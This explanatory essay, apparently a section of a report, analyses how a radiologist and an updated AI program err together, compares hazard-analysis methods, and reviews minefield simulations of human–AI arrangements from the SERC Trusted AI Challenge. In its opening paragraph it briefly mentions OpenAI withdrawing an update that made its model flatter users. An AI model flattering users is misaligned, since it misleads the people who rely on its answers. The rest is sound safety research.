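The score also treats all errors alike. If the 45 new errors were harmless spots that the program now marks, the radiologist would lose a few minutes, but if they were missed tumours, patients could die. Both updates would score 0.95, so a hospital that required 0.98 would reject both, even if the first also found ten large tumours that the old version had missed. A long notice period can also delay a useful change. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering update within days rather than give users a month to prepare.

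These objections are reasons not to make compatibility a condition of release, but the hospital can still use compatibility to find out what the radiologist needs to relearn. It can sort the 45 scans by how much harm a mistake would do and how rarely she now checks that part of the lung, then go through the worst ones with her before the new version goes live. If those scans have something in common, she can learn to watch for it; otherwise, the hospital will have to choose between having her check everything closely for a while and keeping the old version.

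## Assessing the risk of person and machine together

Just after the update, the radiologist caught only 17 of the program's 60 errors in 1,000 scans. Suppose that within a few weeks she has learned enough about the new version to catch 36. She still misses 24, compared with 20 under the old version. A test of the program alone would show only that it makes fewer errors, and a test of her unaided reading would probably show no change. To detect the increase in missed errors, an assessor has to test her and the program together.

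### The joint error rate

Let E be the share of scans the program gets wrong, and A the chance that the radiologist accepts a wrong answer. The share of scans on which a program error reaches the patient is then

joint error = E × A.

The old version errs on 10 per cent of scans and she catches 80 per cent of its errors, so A, the share she misses, is 20 per cent and the joint error is 2.0 per cent. The new version errs on 6 per cent of scans, but she now catches 60 per cent of its errors, so the joint error is 6% × 40% = 2.4 per cent.

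A is a share of the program's errors and E is a share of all scans, so an assessor can't add the two rates. Multiplying them works only if A is measured on errors the program really makes. If the hospital instead plants wrong answers on randomly chosen scans and counts how many she accepts, the result can mislead, as the table shows.

| | Share of scans | Program errs on | She accepts a wrong answer |
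|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scans | 80% | 2% | 12.5% of the time |
| Hard scans | 20% | 22% | 50% of the time |
| All scans | 100% | 6% | 20% for planted errors, 40% for real ones |

With planted errors, the hospital would calculate 6% × 20% = 1.2 per cent, half the true rate, because most of the real errors fall on hard scans, where she is also weakest. The joint error is the product of the averages of E and A, plus their covariance, which here adds the missing 1.2 points. If she were strongest where the program was weakest, the covariance would be negative and the joint error would be lower than the simple product.

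*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats a mammogram reader and a computer aid as one composite system. Such a pair needs diversity as well as redundancy, and co-learning can reduce that diversity by giving both the same blind spots.

The machine's presence can also change A. In an older study of mammography software, reported by the trade publication Patient Care, doctors found 37.4 per cent of the cancers the software had left unmarked when they read without it, but only 30.1 per cent when they read with it. For cancers it had marked, using the software raised their detection rate only from 82.7 to 83.1 per cent. At those rates, the software would have had to mark about 95 per cent of cancers for the gain to offset the loss. A hospital that estimated A from the doctors' unaided reading would have set it too low.

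Averages over readers can hide differences in how a computer aid affects them. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without a computer aid. The aid helped the readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were better at it. A hospital therefore needs to know the error rate of reader and aid together for each reader, or at least for each kind of reader.

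### Severity and the opposite mistake

Risk also depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that before the update, 4 of the 20 errors that got past the radiologist were missed tumours and 16 were harmless spots that led to a needless second scan. After the update, 2 of the 24 are missed tumours and 22 are harmless spots. If a missed tumour does w times as much harm as a needless second scan, the harm per 1,000 scans was 4w + 16 and is now 2w + 22. The update reduces the risk if w is more than 3, as almost anyone would say it is, even though the joint error rate has gone up.

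The hospital should therefore calculate the joint error separately for each kind of mistake, multiply it by the severity and add up the results:

joint risk = Σ Eₖ × Aₖ × Sₖ,

where k runs over the kinds of mistake and S is the severity. This needs far more data than the overall rate. A fall from 4 missed tumours to 2 in 1,000 scans could easily be chance.

So far the radiologist has harmed patients only by accepting wrong answers, but she can also overrule right ones. If O is the chance that she does this, then

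all wrong decisions = E × A + (1 − E) × O.

This optimistically assumes that she replaces every wrong answer she rejects with a right one. The last column of the next table shows what might happen if the hospital warned her about the update and she became suspicious of everything.

| | Old version | New version | New version, warier reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program errs (E) | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| She accepts a wrong answer (A) | 20% | 40% | 20% |
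| Errors that get past her | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| She overrules a right answer (O) | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Right answers she spoils | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| All wrong decisions | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.0% |

The warning halves the number of program errors she misses but raises the total number of errors, because the program is right so often that even a small rise in O adds many new ones. Whether the hospital should still give the warning depends again on how severe the errors are. It may be worth giving if she mostly overrules the program by ordering needless scans, but not if she deletes correct marks on tumours.

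### Do people and machines do better together?

A pair beats the program alone only if the person corrects more answers than she spoils:

E × (1 − A) > (1 − E) × O.

With the new version, the radiologist corrects 3.6 per cent of scans and spoils 0.9 per cent, so she clearly helps. Suppose a later version errs on only 1 per cent of scans. If she still catches 60 per cent of the errors and overrules 1 per cent of the right answers, she corrects 0.6 per cent of scans and spoils almost 1 per cent. The hospital would then make fewer mistakes without her, although she is as careful as before.

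*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

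People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people spoiled more of the AI's answers than they corrected. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

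The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or machine alone in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is mostly what reading a scan involves. They seemed to do better in tasks where people created something (g = 0.19), though that gain was not statistically significant.

Comparing a person and machine together with whichever performs better alone sets a demanding standard, and not always the right one. Where the law or the hospital requires a radiologist, the realistic alternative to the pair is the radiologist alone, and the pair usually performs better. The experiments also measured average performance rather than risk. A radiologist who slightly lowers overall accuracy may still protect patients if she catches the worst errors.

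Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reply they revised in August 2026. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The pessimistic average therefore describes people who had little chance to learn about the AI they were working with.

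Results were better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), although the interval for the difference just included zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This fits the idea that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the outcome. But the figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 results, and no study varied feedback experimentally. Studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test its effect directly.

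The objection is a strong criticism of the evidence, but it gives less reason for optimism about the hospital. Though the radiologist has years to learn, her feedback is late and patchy, and the program changes before she has finished learning.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the evidence in October 2026 with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. They used AI agents to find and read the papers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Pairs did relatively better when people and AI handled separate parts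 of the task. That fits the formula, since a person can't worsen an answer she has no part in, but the studies may have differed in other ways.

### Starting from failures

The hospital can use the joint error rate to measure how often things go wrong, provided that someone has listed what could go wrong. Engineers make these lists using hazard analysis. According to *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015), the two classic methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from faults in the parts to hazards, and fault trees, which work downwards from a hazard to the faults that could cause it.

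In an FMEA, the hospital's engineers would list each part of the system, the ways it could fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. They would then score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Since the radiologist catches most errors, "The program gives a wrong answer on a tumour" might score 3 for difficulty of detection. With 9 for severity and 6 for frequency, its risk priority number would be 162.

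After the update, the engineers lower the frequency score to 4, and the risk priority number falls to 108. But the detection score of 3 was based on a reader who caught four errors in five. If they raise it to 5 because the radiologist now catches fewer, the number becomes 180, higher than before the update. FMEA can capture the problem, but only if someone rescores a part that nobody modified. It is also weak on harm that arises when every part works as intended. For example, neither the program nor the radiologist has failed if the program gets better at one kind of scan and the radiologist sensibly checks those scans less.

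A fault tree would begin with the event "a wrong report reaches the patient". One branch leads to an AND gate, which requires both that the program errs and that the radiologist accepts the error. Another branch covers correct answers that she overrules. The analyst assumes that the events under the AND gate are independent and multiplies their probabilities, which gives 10% × 20% = 2.0 per cent for the old version. If the analyst then changes only the program's error rate, the result for the new version is 6% × 20% = 1.2 per cent. The hospital would therefore expect 40 per cent fewer errors to reach patients, when in fact 20 per cent more would.

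The analyst could fix this by making the person's acceptance rate depend on the version in use. The analyst could also add a shared cause, such as the person's careless deletions, to the tree beneath both events. But the method gives no particular help in finding shared causes, so the analyst has to know about them first.

### Starting from unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways that control of a system could be lost, whether or not any part has failed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends it for software with machine-learning components because it covers people as well as technology, and can treat training, human oversight and even regulation as controls. The hospital could apply STPA's four steps as follows.

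The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the loss is a cancer that goes untreated, and the hazard is a report of "clear" when there is a tumour.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what and what information each controller gets back. The radiologist controls the report, and gets back the program's marks and, much later, some biopsy results. The team that retrains the program controls its behaviour, and gets back the radiologist's corrections and the results of the team's own tests.

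In the third step, they ask how each control action could be unsafe.

| How an action can be unsafe | The radiologist | The retraining team |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Doesn't search near the collarbone herself | Doesn't tell her where the new version errs |
| Wrong | Deletes a correct mark | Uses her unchecked deletions as labels |
| Badly timed | Looks at the marks before searching the scan | Installs a version before testing it with readers |
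| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Goes on skipping the middle of the lung after the update | Keeps an old threshold after the scores have changed |

Finally, the analysts look for the reasons behind each unsafe action, including false beliefs. In STPA, every controller has a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. The radiologist's picture may still be of the old version. The retraining software in effect has a process model too, because it treats each deletion as proof that there was no tumour. Neither controller gets the feedback needed to correct its model. From these findings the analysts derive safety constraints, such as requiring a second reader to confirm each deletion before it becomes a label. They then repeat the analysis with the new controls in place, because the second reader has habits too.

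This method comes closest of the three to addressing co-learning, because it counts an outdated belief as a cause in its own right. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including one under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies. They point out that the warning model alone could pass an audit, but a doctor who trusted it too much or misread an alarm could still misdiagnose a baby. The program can also become a controller, rather than the adviser shown in the diagram, if a hospital requires doctors to follow its warnings.

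Rismani and colleagues adapted the method into guidelines they call PHASE. Among other changes, these add causes that conventional STPA does not usually consider: retraining, updates or wider use that existing safeguards do not keep up with. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) similarly extend the method by drawing control loops around the development of a machine-learning model, including its data. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake. For the hospital, either approach would include the archive of corrections in the diagram, whereas a study of the finished program might leave it out.

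MammoBot, a robot for breast screening, has two arms that hold patients who lack the upper-body strength to keep still for an X-ray. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) first applied SHARD, a method for examining what would happen if each step of the procedure were missing, unprompted, early, late or wrong in value. This revealed problems such as an X-ray taken before the arms were stable. They then used STPA to examine the actions of the people involved. The radiographer might approve a movement without checking its safety margins, or rely too much on the automation, and the patient might move before the robot had returned to rest. In response, the team required safeguards such as a pause after each change of posture and a fresh check after any interruption.

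The study doesn't show which method finds more hazards, because the team assigned technical faults to SHARD and human actions to STPA. MammoBot is still a prototype, so nobody knows which hazards the analysis missed. For co-learning, it matters that a patient would meet the robot only about once every three years, while the radiographer would work with it regularly. The radiographer could become casual about it while most patients were still beginners.

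Some direct evidence suggests that STPA finds more than the older methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA to analyse safety-critical software were on average 12 per cent more effective than those who used FMEA and 21 per cent more effective than those who used fault trees. They also took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. The experiment did not involve a system that learned.

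STPA's main weakness here is that it doesn't estimate likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes. It can show how the update might lead the radiologist to miss more errors, but not whether the figure has risen from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent. The hospital therefore needs the joint calculation as well as the list of hazards. Rismani and colleagues add that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of how people work together, such as how colleagues influence each other. Results also depend on what the analysts choose to include.

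The table sets out what each method would contribute and what the hospital would have to revisit.

| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss when both sides adapt | What to redo after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Ways each part can fail, ranked | Harm without a failed part; changes in how well she detects errors | Frequency and detection scores for every failure |
| Fault tree | Combinations of events that cause a wrong report | Causes shared between branches | All the probabilities, including hers, and the shared causes |
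| STPA | Unsafe actions, missing feedback and outdated beliefs | How often any of this happens | The control structure and what each side assumes about the other |

For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), one researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each FMEA or STPA of a single part of an AI development process. If the model is retrained weekly, doing even one such analysis from scratch for each version would take more than 500 hours a year. So the hospital would have to keep the diagrams and revisit only the entries that a change could affect.

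It would also need to schedule some reviews between updates, because growing trust, fatigue or gradual loss of skill could lower the radiologist's catch rate even if the program didn't change.

### Updating the estimate in service

*Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) proposes running risk assessment as a loop, so that new evidence changes it automatically. The process is for robots that share a workspace with people. The paper's example is a robot arm that sorts objects on a conveyor belt and learns from an operator's gestures while it works. If it learns badly, it may move unexpectedly and hit the operator.

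The process has three stages. First, engineers describe the situations that could cause harm, along with "domain features", measurable conditions such as lighting that affect what the robot can perceive. Second, they turn each situation into an assurance case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and gather evidence for it in simulation. A search program varies the conditions to find when the robot comes too close to the person. Third, software summarises the results as simple rules, which engineers use to change the workplace or retrain the robot. The estimated likelihoods are then used to update the description of the risks, and the cycle repeats.

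Adigun and colleagues ran parts of this in a simulator. When the belt sped up from 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second, the arm moved faster and so needed a larger safety zone. The operator's left hand ended up close to the arm and partly hidden from the camera. In another example, the rules showed that violations were very likely when the light fell below 100 lux, so a factory could reduce the risk with better lamps.

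The researchers call the rest their vision. The loop ran on simulated scenes rather than a working robot's daily record, and the simulated person did not learn. Adigun and colleagues acknowledge that people's reliance on the machine can change over time and that existing models of human behaviour do not fully capture this. The likelihoods also need careful interpretation, because a search designed to find violations will produce them more often than ordinary factory work would. The share of simulated runs that contain violations is therefore not the probability of an accident at work.

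Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes a much faster loop for humanoid robots, in which the robot itself estimates the chance of an accident from small warning signs, or precursors. A foot slips slightly, for instance, then the torso jerks, then the centre of mass moves too far to one side. If m is the number of different kinds of precursor in a short period and q is how often they occur, the estimated probability of an accident is

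P = (1 − exp(−cq)) / (1 + exp(−a(m − b))).

The numerator rises towards 1 as precursors recur. The denominator makes P climb steeply once the number of different kinds of precursor reaches b. Wen defines trust as 1 − P. This is the robot's confidence that it can carry on safely, so it differs from a person's trust in the robot. When this value falls below 0.3, the robot stops stepping, spreads its arms and stiffens its joints.

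With a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2, one precursor gives P = 0.12. Two give about 0.45 (the paper has 0.46) and three give 0.81, so trust falls from 0.88 to 0.19 in just over a second, and the robot reacts at the third precursor. Wen reports that raising or lowering b by one preserves the general pattern. But this does change whether and when the robot reacts. If b is 3, three precursors give P = 0.49, trust stays above 0.5 and the robot doesn't react. If b is 1, it reacts at the second precursor.

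Choosing b therefore requires good data, which the study could not supply. Wen collected 126 events from publications, company reports and online videos and found 241 precursors in them, but every event ended in a hazard. To learn how often a slip leads to a fall, a developer would also have to count the slips that robots recovered from. The robot prevented the fall in one simulated case, and Wen does not claim experimental validation.

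The method accounts for the person only through visible behaviour, such as suddenly reaching in or looking away. An operator who has seen the robot recover fifty times may start standing closer to it. The risk of injury would then be greater for the same three signs, but the formula would stay the same.

A machine could also try to learn what its partner considers risky. *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017) models this as a game in which both sides want to keep the person's costs low, but only the person knows how much risk she will tolerate. An investment program, for example, could revise its estimate each time a client overrode one of its trades. The paper evaluates the idea with numerical examples. In its model, the person's attitude to risk never changes, so only the machine learns. In a hospital, a further difficulty is that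 the radiologist's tolerance for missed tumours may differ from the patient's.

The hospital could update its own joint estimate without these methods, using the same confirmed scans that it would mix into the radiologist's work to measure her reliance, but small samples would again make the estimate imprecise. If she accepts 20 of 50 errors, the estimate of A is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 26 to 55. With E at 6 per cent, the joint error could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, so the hospital couldn't tell whether it was above or below the old 2.0. At the same observed acceptance rate, it would need about 200 errors to tell, and the program makes that many in about 3,500 scans.

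## Trust metrics tried in a simulated minefield

Researchers can repeat a simulated mission thousands of times in the time it takes to read a few scans, whereas a hospital may wait months to see 200 errors. SERC had called for new ways to assess risk and trust in its roadmap. In 2024 and 2025, it ran the Trusted AI Challenge to look for methods of building trust into AI-enabled systems. It asked university teams to guide troops through simulated mined terrain with drones, ground vehicles, an AI mine detector and a human expert.

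### The mission and its rules

A drone flies ahead and films the ground. The detector or the expert then estimates whether the footage shows a mine. A ground vehicle drives the chosen route and clears any mines it meets so the troops can follow. The detector is fast, but its accuracy varies a lot with the terrain. The expert is slower and sometimes more accurate. Each team has to decide where to send the machines and whose estimate to use.

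The teams could not retrain or modify the detector, although its training conditions did not fully match the mission. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024) quotes the project's leader, Peter Beling, as saying the teams could do "anything to manage the circumstances except improve the AI". Organisations that buy an AI component from a vendor are often in the same position.

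The challenge had three phases. In summer 2024 the teams worked on concepts, using placeholder accuracy figures for a grid of 100 cells. The ground vehicle found and cleared every mine at this stage, so a wrong estimate caused delays but no deaths (Beling, 2024, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering*). That autumn the teams built prototypes in a simulator. The organisers then made the simulator more realistic by basing the accuracy figures on data from test events, held at two sites in the morning and at night, and by laying the mines as an Army field manual prescribes. The last phase, in spring 2025, added more sensors and made mistakes potentially lethal. Seven teams started and six finished, because the University of Arizona missed the last phase (Saliba, 2025, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*).

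### What the judges scored

Seven judges read each team's final paper and watched its presentation. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with twelve favourable statements about the team's work.

Three of the statements dealt with the sponsor's main questions: whether the team's engineering activities built trust, whether its infrastructure could validate that trust, and whether it had identified the skills a development team would need. Four were about the design's use of extra sensors, response to damage and lethal conditions, reusable design patterns, and monitoring and management of risk. The other five covered quantitative methods, best practices, novelty, the feasibility of the team's future plans, and how clear and transferable its methods were.

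The organisers dropped each team's highest and lowest scores. According to Saliba, they also counted only the scores from industry and sponsor judges, to remove academic bias. These precautions make the ranking fairer, but the scores measure how convincing experienced people found each method. No statement covered whether an operator's trust matched what the system could do.

In SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025), McDermott calls the challenge the first competition to isolate human–machine trust as a "primary analyzable outcome". The best way to test that claim is to examine the teams' own metrics.

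### Two metrics on a short path

The University of Virginia team, one of the top performers, chose its routes by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. The rewards depended on distance to the goal, scanning and encounters with hazards. Even when such software finds a good route, an operator may not be able to tell why it chose that route, so the team added two metrics that an operator could follow.

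The *accuracy avoidance ratio* is the share of the ground vehicle's moves into cells where the detector is right less than 50 per cent of the time, so a lower ratio is better. The *surrounding scan confidence* is the average predicted accuracy of the cells scanned around the vehicle, and higher values are better.

The placeholder figures from the first phase are enough to show how the metrics work. This is the part of the grid around a short path.

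| | Column 5 | Column 6 | Column 7 | Column 8 | Column 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Row 4 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Row 5 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Suppose the vehicle starts in row 4, column 5, and moves three cells to the right, and the drone scans all eight neighbouring cells after each move. The vehicle enters cells with accuracies of 0.56, 0.57 and 0.95. None is below 0.50, so the avoidance ratio is 0 out of 3, a perfect score. The neighbouring cells average 0.71 after the first move, 0.78 after the second and 0.86 after the third. The scan confidence for the path is the mean of these three averages, 0.78.

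Every path on this grid gets a perfect avoidance ratio, because the lowest accuracy among the 100 cells is 0.56. The metric may have been more useful with the later data, but 50 per cent is a strange threshold. Suppose a quarter of the cells hold mines, and the detector is equally accurate on mined and clear ground. A report of "clear" then lowers the chance of a mine from 25 per cent to under 2 per cent where the detector is 95 per cent accurate, but only to 21 per cent where it is 56 per cent accurate, which makes the report almost useless there. With a threshold of 60 per cent, two of the three moves would count against the path.

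Accuracy also combines two very different mistakes, missed mines and false alarms. With mines in a quarter of the cells, a detector that labelled every cell "clear" would be right 75 per cent of the time but miss every mine.

The scan confidence has a different weakness, since it is 0.78 after the second move even though the vehicle has just entered a cell where the detector is barely better than chance. If a team rewarded its software for a high score, the software might also end up scanning mostly easy ground.

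Both metrics describe how reliable the detector is at the vehicle's location, which an operator could use to decide when to be careful. But the team's definition of trust, taken from an Army leadership manual, involves reliance on others and confidence in their abilities, and neither metric measures these. The path would get the same score whether the operator ignored the detector completely or believed all of its output.

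The Arizona team came closer to measuring trust before it dropped out. In *Trusted AI SE*, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues proposed that soldiers must believe, to some minimum degree, that the cleared path is safe. They marked this requirement as "not explicit" in the mission. They also set a minimum for the likelihood that the path really is clear. Without this second minimum, the first would reward overtrust, because soldiers who believed a dangerous path was safe would pass. Comparing the likelihood that the path is clear with the soldiers' estimate of it would give their calibration error.

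### Trust requirements in the V-model

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. The left side runs down from users' needs to specifications for the system and its parts, and then to the parts themselves. The right side runs back up as engineers test the parts, then the assembled system, and finally check that it meets users' needs. Each test on the right corresponds to a specification on the left.

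Virginia Tech added trust to this V-model. In its version, engineers hold design workshops with users and write requirements for trust alongside the usual ones. They decide in advance who has authority over which decisions, and design the system to fail safely. They train users in realistic scenarios to calibrate the users' trust, and test the system with people in the loop. Once the system is in service, they monitor trust and follow a set procedure for repairing it after a failure.

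The main advantage is that someone has to write down what trust should look like before the system exists, while the design is still easy to change. For the hospital, a testable requirement would be "Four weeks after an update, readers accept no more than a fifth of the program's wrong marks and overrule no more than one in a hundred of its right answers." "Radiologists should trust the program" would be useless as a requirement because nobody could fail it.

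The V-model itself doesn't provide such numbers. The challenge couldn't show whether the additions help, because no team built the same system with and without them. The repair procedure also needs a test of trust calibration, because an apology alone can restore trust.

Two other teams worked on the evidence that such tests would need. Stevens Institute of Technology ran thousands of randomised missions, which were more efficient than a human-only baseline, and logged the AI's decisions for operators to review afterwards. Old Dominion University displayed the AI's confidence and the terrain before each action. The organisers say this improved operators' trust, but such a display is useful only if it helps operators tell good estimates from bad ones.

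### Choosing between the expert and the detector

Purdue University had its software learn by trial and error whether to use the expert or the detector on each kind of ground. The method is called a *multi-armed bandit*, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose the expert has been right on 8 of 10 rocky roads and the detector on 6 of 10. The software would mostly choose the expert on rocky roads but still try the detector now and then, in case those ten roads were unrepresentative.

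The team came to favour the expert on rocky and swampy ground and the detector on sandy and wooded ground. This part of the challenge most resembles learning in service, because the division of work changed with experience even though the detector didn't. The method depends on finding out soon afterwards whether the expert or the detector was right. Driving a vehicle down the road reveals this within the hour, whereas the hospital may wait a year. Simple versions of the method also assume that each option's success rate stays the same. If someone improved the detector, the software would take some time to register the change on rocky ground because of the detector's poor record there.

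In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) of George Washington University sort human–AI arrangements by whose action is strictly necessary to complete the control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Where only one party is necessary, they also ask what prompts the other to take part, and whether it can operate the controls directly or only influence whoever does.

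| Who must act | What the other party does | With direct control | With indirect control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | AI steps in unasked | AI-on-the-loop | AI-over-the-loop |
| Human | AI helps when the human asks | AI-along-the-loop | AI-under-the-loop |
| AI | Human steps in unasked | Human-on-the-loop | Human-over-the-loop |
| AI | Human helps when the AI asks | Human-along-the-loop | Human-under-the-loop |

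If the human and the AI must both act, the human may approve a single plan, choose from several, or divide the work with the AI as a team.

The names are easy to confuse, but the distinctions matter in practice. An emergency brake operates the car directly, while a lane departure warning works only through the driver. The hospital's program, which marks scans unasked but can't write the report, is AI-over-the-loop. If the hospital let the program report easy scans by itself and send the hard ones to the radiologist, the program would become the main actor and the radiologist would be along the loop. She would never see the program's errors on scans it classified as easy, and an estimate of joint risk from the old arrangement would no longer apply.

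The classification also shows that some policies leave much undecided. Singh and Szajnfarber give the example of a rule that a human must have supervisory authority over any AI system's decision to use deadly force. An engineer could meet this rule by having someone approve each action, but giving that person a veto might also satisfy it, and the two designs would put very different demands on the person.

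### Twenty-one ways to cross a minefield

Singh and Szajnfarber used the minefield to test whether the arrangement matters when the AI stays the same. In the first version of their simulation, the results of mixed arrangements did not simply fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone. The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines changed how some arrangements compared.

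That version included a simple model of changing trust. When the simulated human had to approve the AI's estimates, each correct estimate lowered the confidence the human required to accept the next one, and hitting a mine raised it by 20 per cent. The rule resembles how people's trust builds slowly and drops sharply, but the researchers wrote it themselves rather than deriving it from watching operators.

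In 2026 the pair published a larger study with 21 arrangements, made by combining seven ways of classifying a road as mined or clear with three ways of choosing a detour. The vehicle set out on the shortest route, and when a road on it looked mined, the system scanned the roads around it and picked another. Under the AI's own rule for choosing, a road's expected time was

driving time + 60 minutes × the estimated chance of a mine.

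To compare routes, the AI multiplied the chance of a mine by the 60 minutes needed to remove one and added the result to the travel time. A 20-minute road with a 30 per cent chance of a mine counted as 38 minutes, so the AI would prefer a 28-minute diagonal with a 5 per cent chance, which counted as 31. Hitting a mine only delayed the vehicle by an hour, so the study is more informative about the risk of delay than about the risk to life.

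The researchers first varied the size of the map, from 5 by 5 points to 15 by 15, with mines on a quarter of the roads. They ran 5,000 missions in each environment. On small maps, the arrangements hit similar numbers of mines. On larger ones, the human alone and the human approver hit noticeably more, while the AI alone remained steady. A team that divided the roads between human and AI by terrain also did well.

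Much of this follows from an assumption about fatigue. Each decision lowered the bottom of the simulated human's accuracy range by 0.3 per cent and the top by 0.2 per cent. If those are percentage points, a human who starts at 70 to 85 per cent on rocky ground falls to 55 to 75 per cent after 50 decisions, the same range as the AI. The human also became more willing to accept the AI's answers. Real people tire too, but not necessarily at that rate, and good working conditions can slow the decline. The same fatigue did much more harm in some arrangements than in others, which is the more informative result.

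The second experiment replaced the mixed terrain with maps of a single kind. The 21 arrangements form 210 pairs, and the researchers tested whether the change affected the two arrangements in each pair differently. The last two columns show how many pairs had a statistically significant difference of at least a small size.

| Terrain | AI accuracy (%) | Human accuracy (%) | Pairs that differed in time | Pairs that differed in mines hit |
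|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | 80–85 | 70–80 | 161 | 146 |
| Rocky | 55–75 | 70–85 | 135 | 92 |
| Grassy | 65–75 | 75–85 | 135 | 71 |
| Swampy | 60–70 | 65–70 | 137 | 26 |
| Wooded | 55–75 | 65–75 | 52 | 38 |

The arrangement mattered most on sand, probably because that was the only terrain where the AI was more accurate than the human. The human alone and the human who could ask the AI for help were the least affected by changes of terrain, though they weren't always the fastest or the safest. The human approver and the AI that could ask a human for help were among the most affected, which suggests that adding a human approver doesn't necessarily make a system robust.

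The team that divided the work had coped well with larger maps, but its results varied widely between terrains. On an all-rocky map, its rule gave every road to the human, so the work was not divided at all. The rule also gave swamps to the AI, whereas Purdue gave them to the human. In this study's figures, the human and the AI were almost equally accurate in swamps and the AI was faster, so the better choice depends on how much saving a few minutes matters.

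The researchers chose the accuracy ranges to represent a steady human and an erratic AI, so the study can't establish that real people and detectors differ in this way. It shows that a tester who knows both accuracies still can't predict how well the pair will do without knowing how they work together. The researchers suggest that an organisation might therefore switch arrangements when conditions change, which is likely to be far easier than changing the AI. They acknowledge that little theory or evidence exists on how easily operators can switch. A radiologist who has learned when to overrule a program would have to learn a different skill if the program began selecting which cases to refer to her.

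The simulation also assumed that a human was always free to help. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has fewer remote helpers than cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. That assumption failed when power cuts in San Francisco stalled many of the cars at once.

### What learning would add

None of this work tested co-learning. The detector stayed fixed, and in the simulations the human expert was a set of accuracy figures and rules. In the 2026 study, the expert's and the detector's confidence also exactly equalled their accuracy, so the study excluded cases where either was confidently wrong, which is where miscalibrated trust causes most of its harm.

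The organisers recognise part of the gap. SERC lists evaluation with real operators among the next steps, and Saliba adds studying the effect of letting teams modify the detector. Other researchers in the same community already study people's trust directly. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) describes work by Jessica Lee of Arizona State University, who compared AI interfaces for tasks such as intelligence analysis. Clear communication, awareness of context and proactive feedback increased both trust and performance, although higher trust is only an improvement if the system is trustworthy.

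The simulated minefield would be a good place to combine these approaches because the location of every mine is known. Each operator could run 50 missions and, before every move, estimate the probability that the road was clear. The researchers could immediately compare each estimate with the actual mine locations, and retrain the detector every ten missions on what the vehicle had found.

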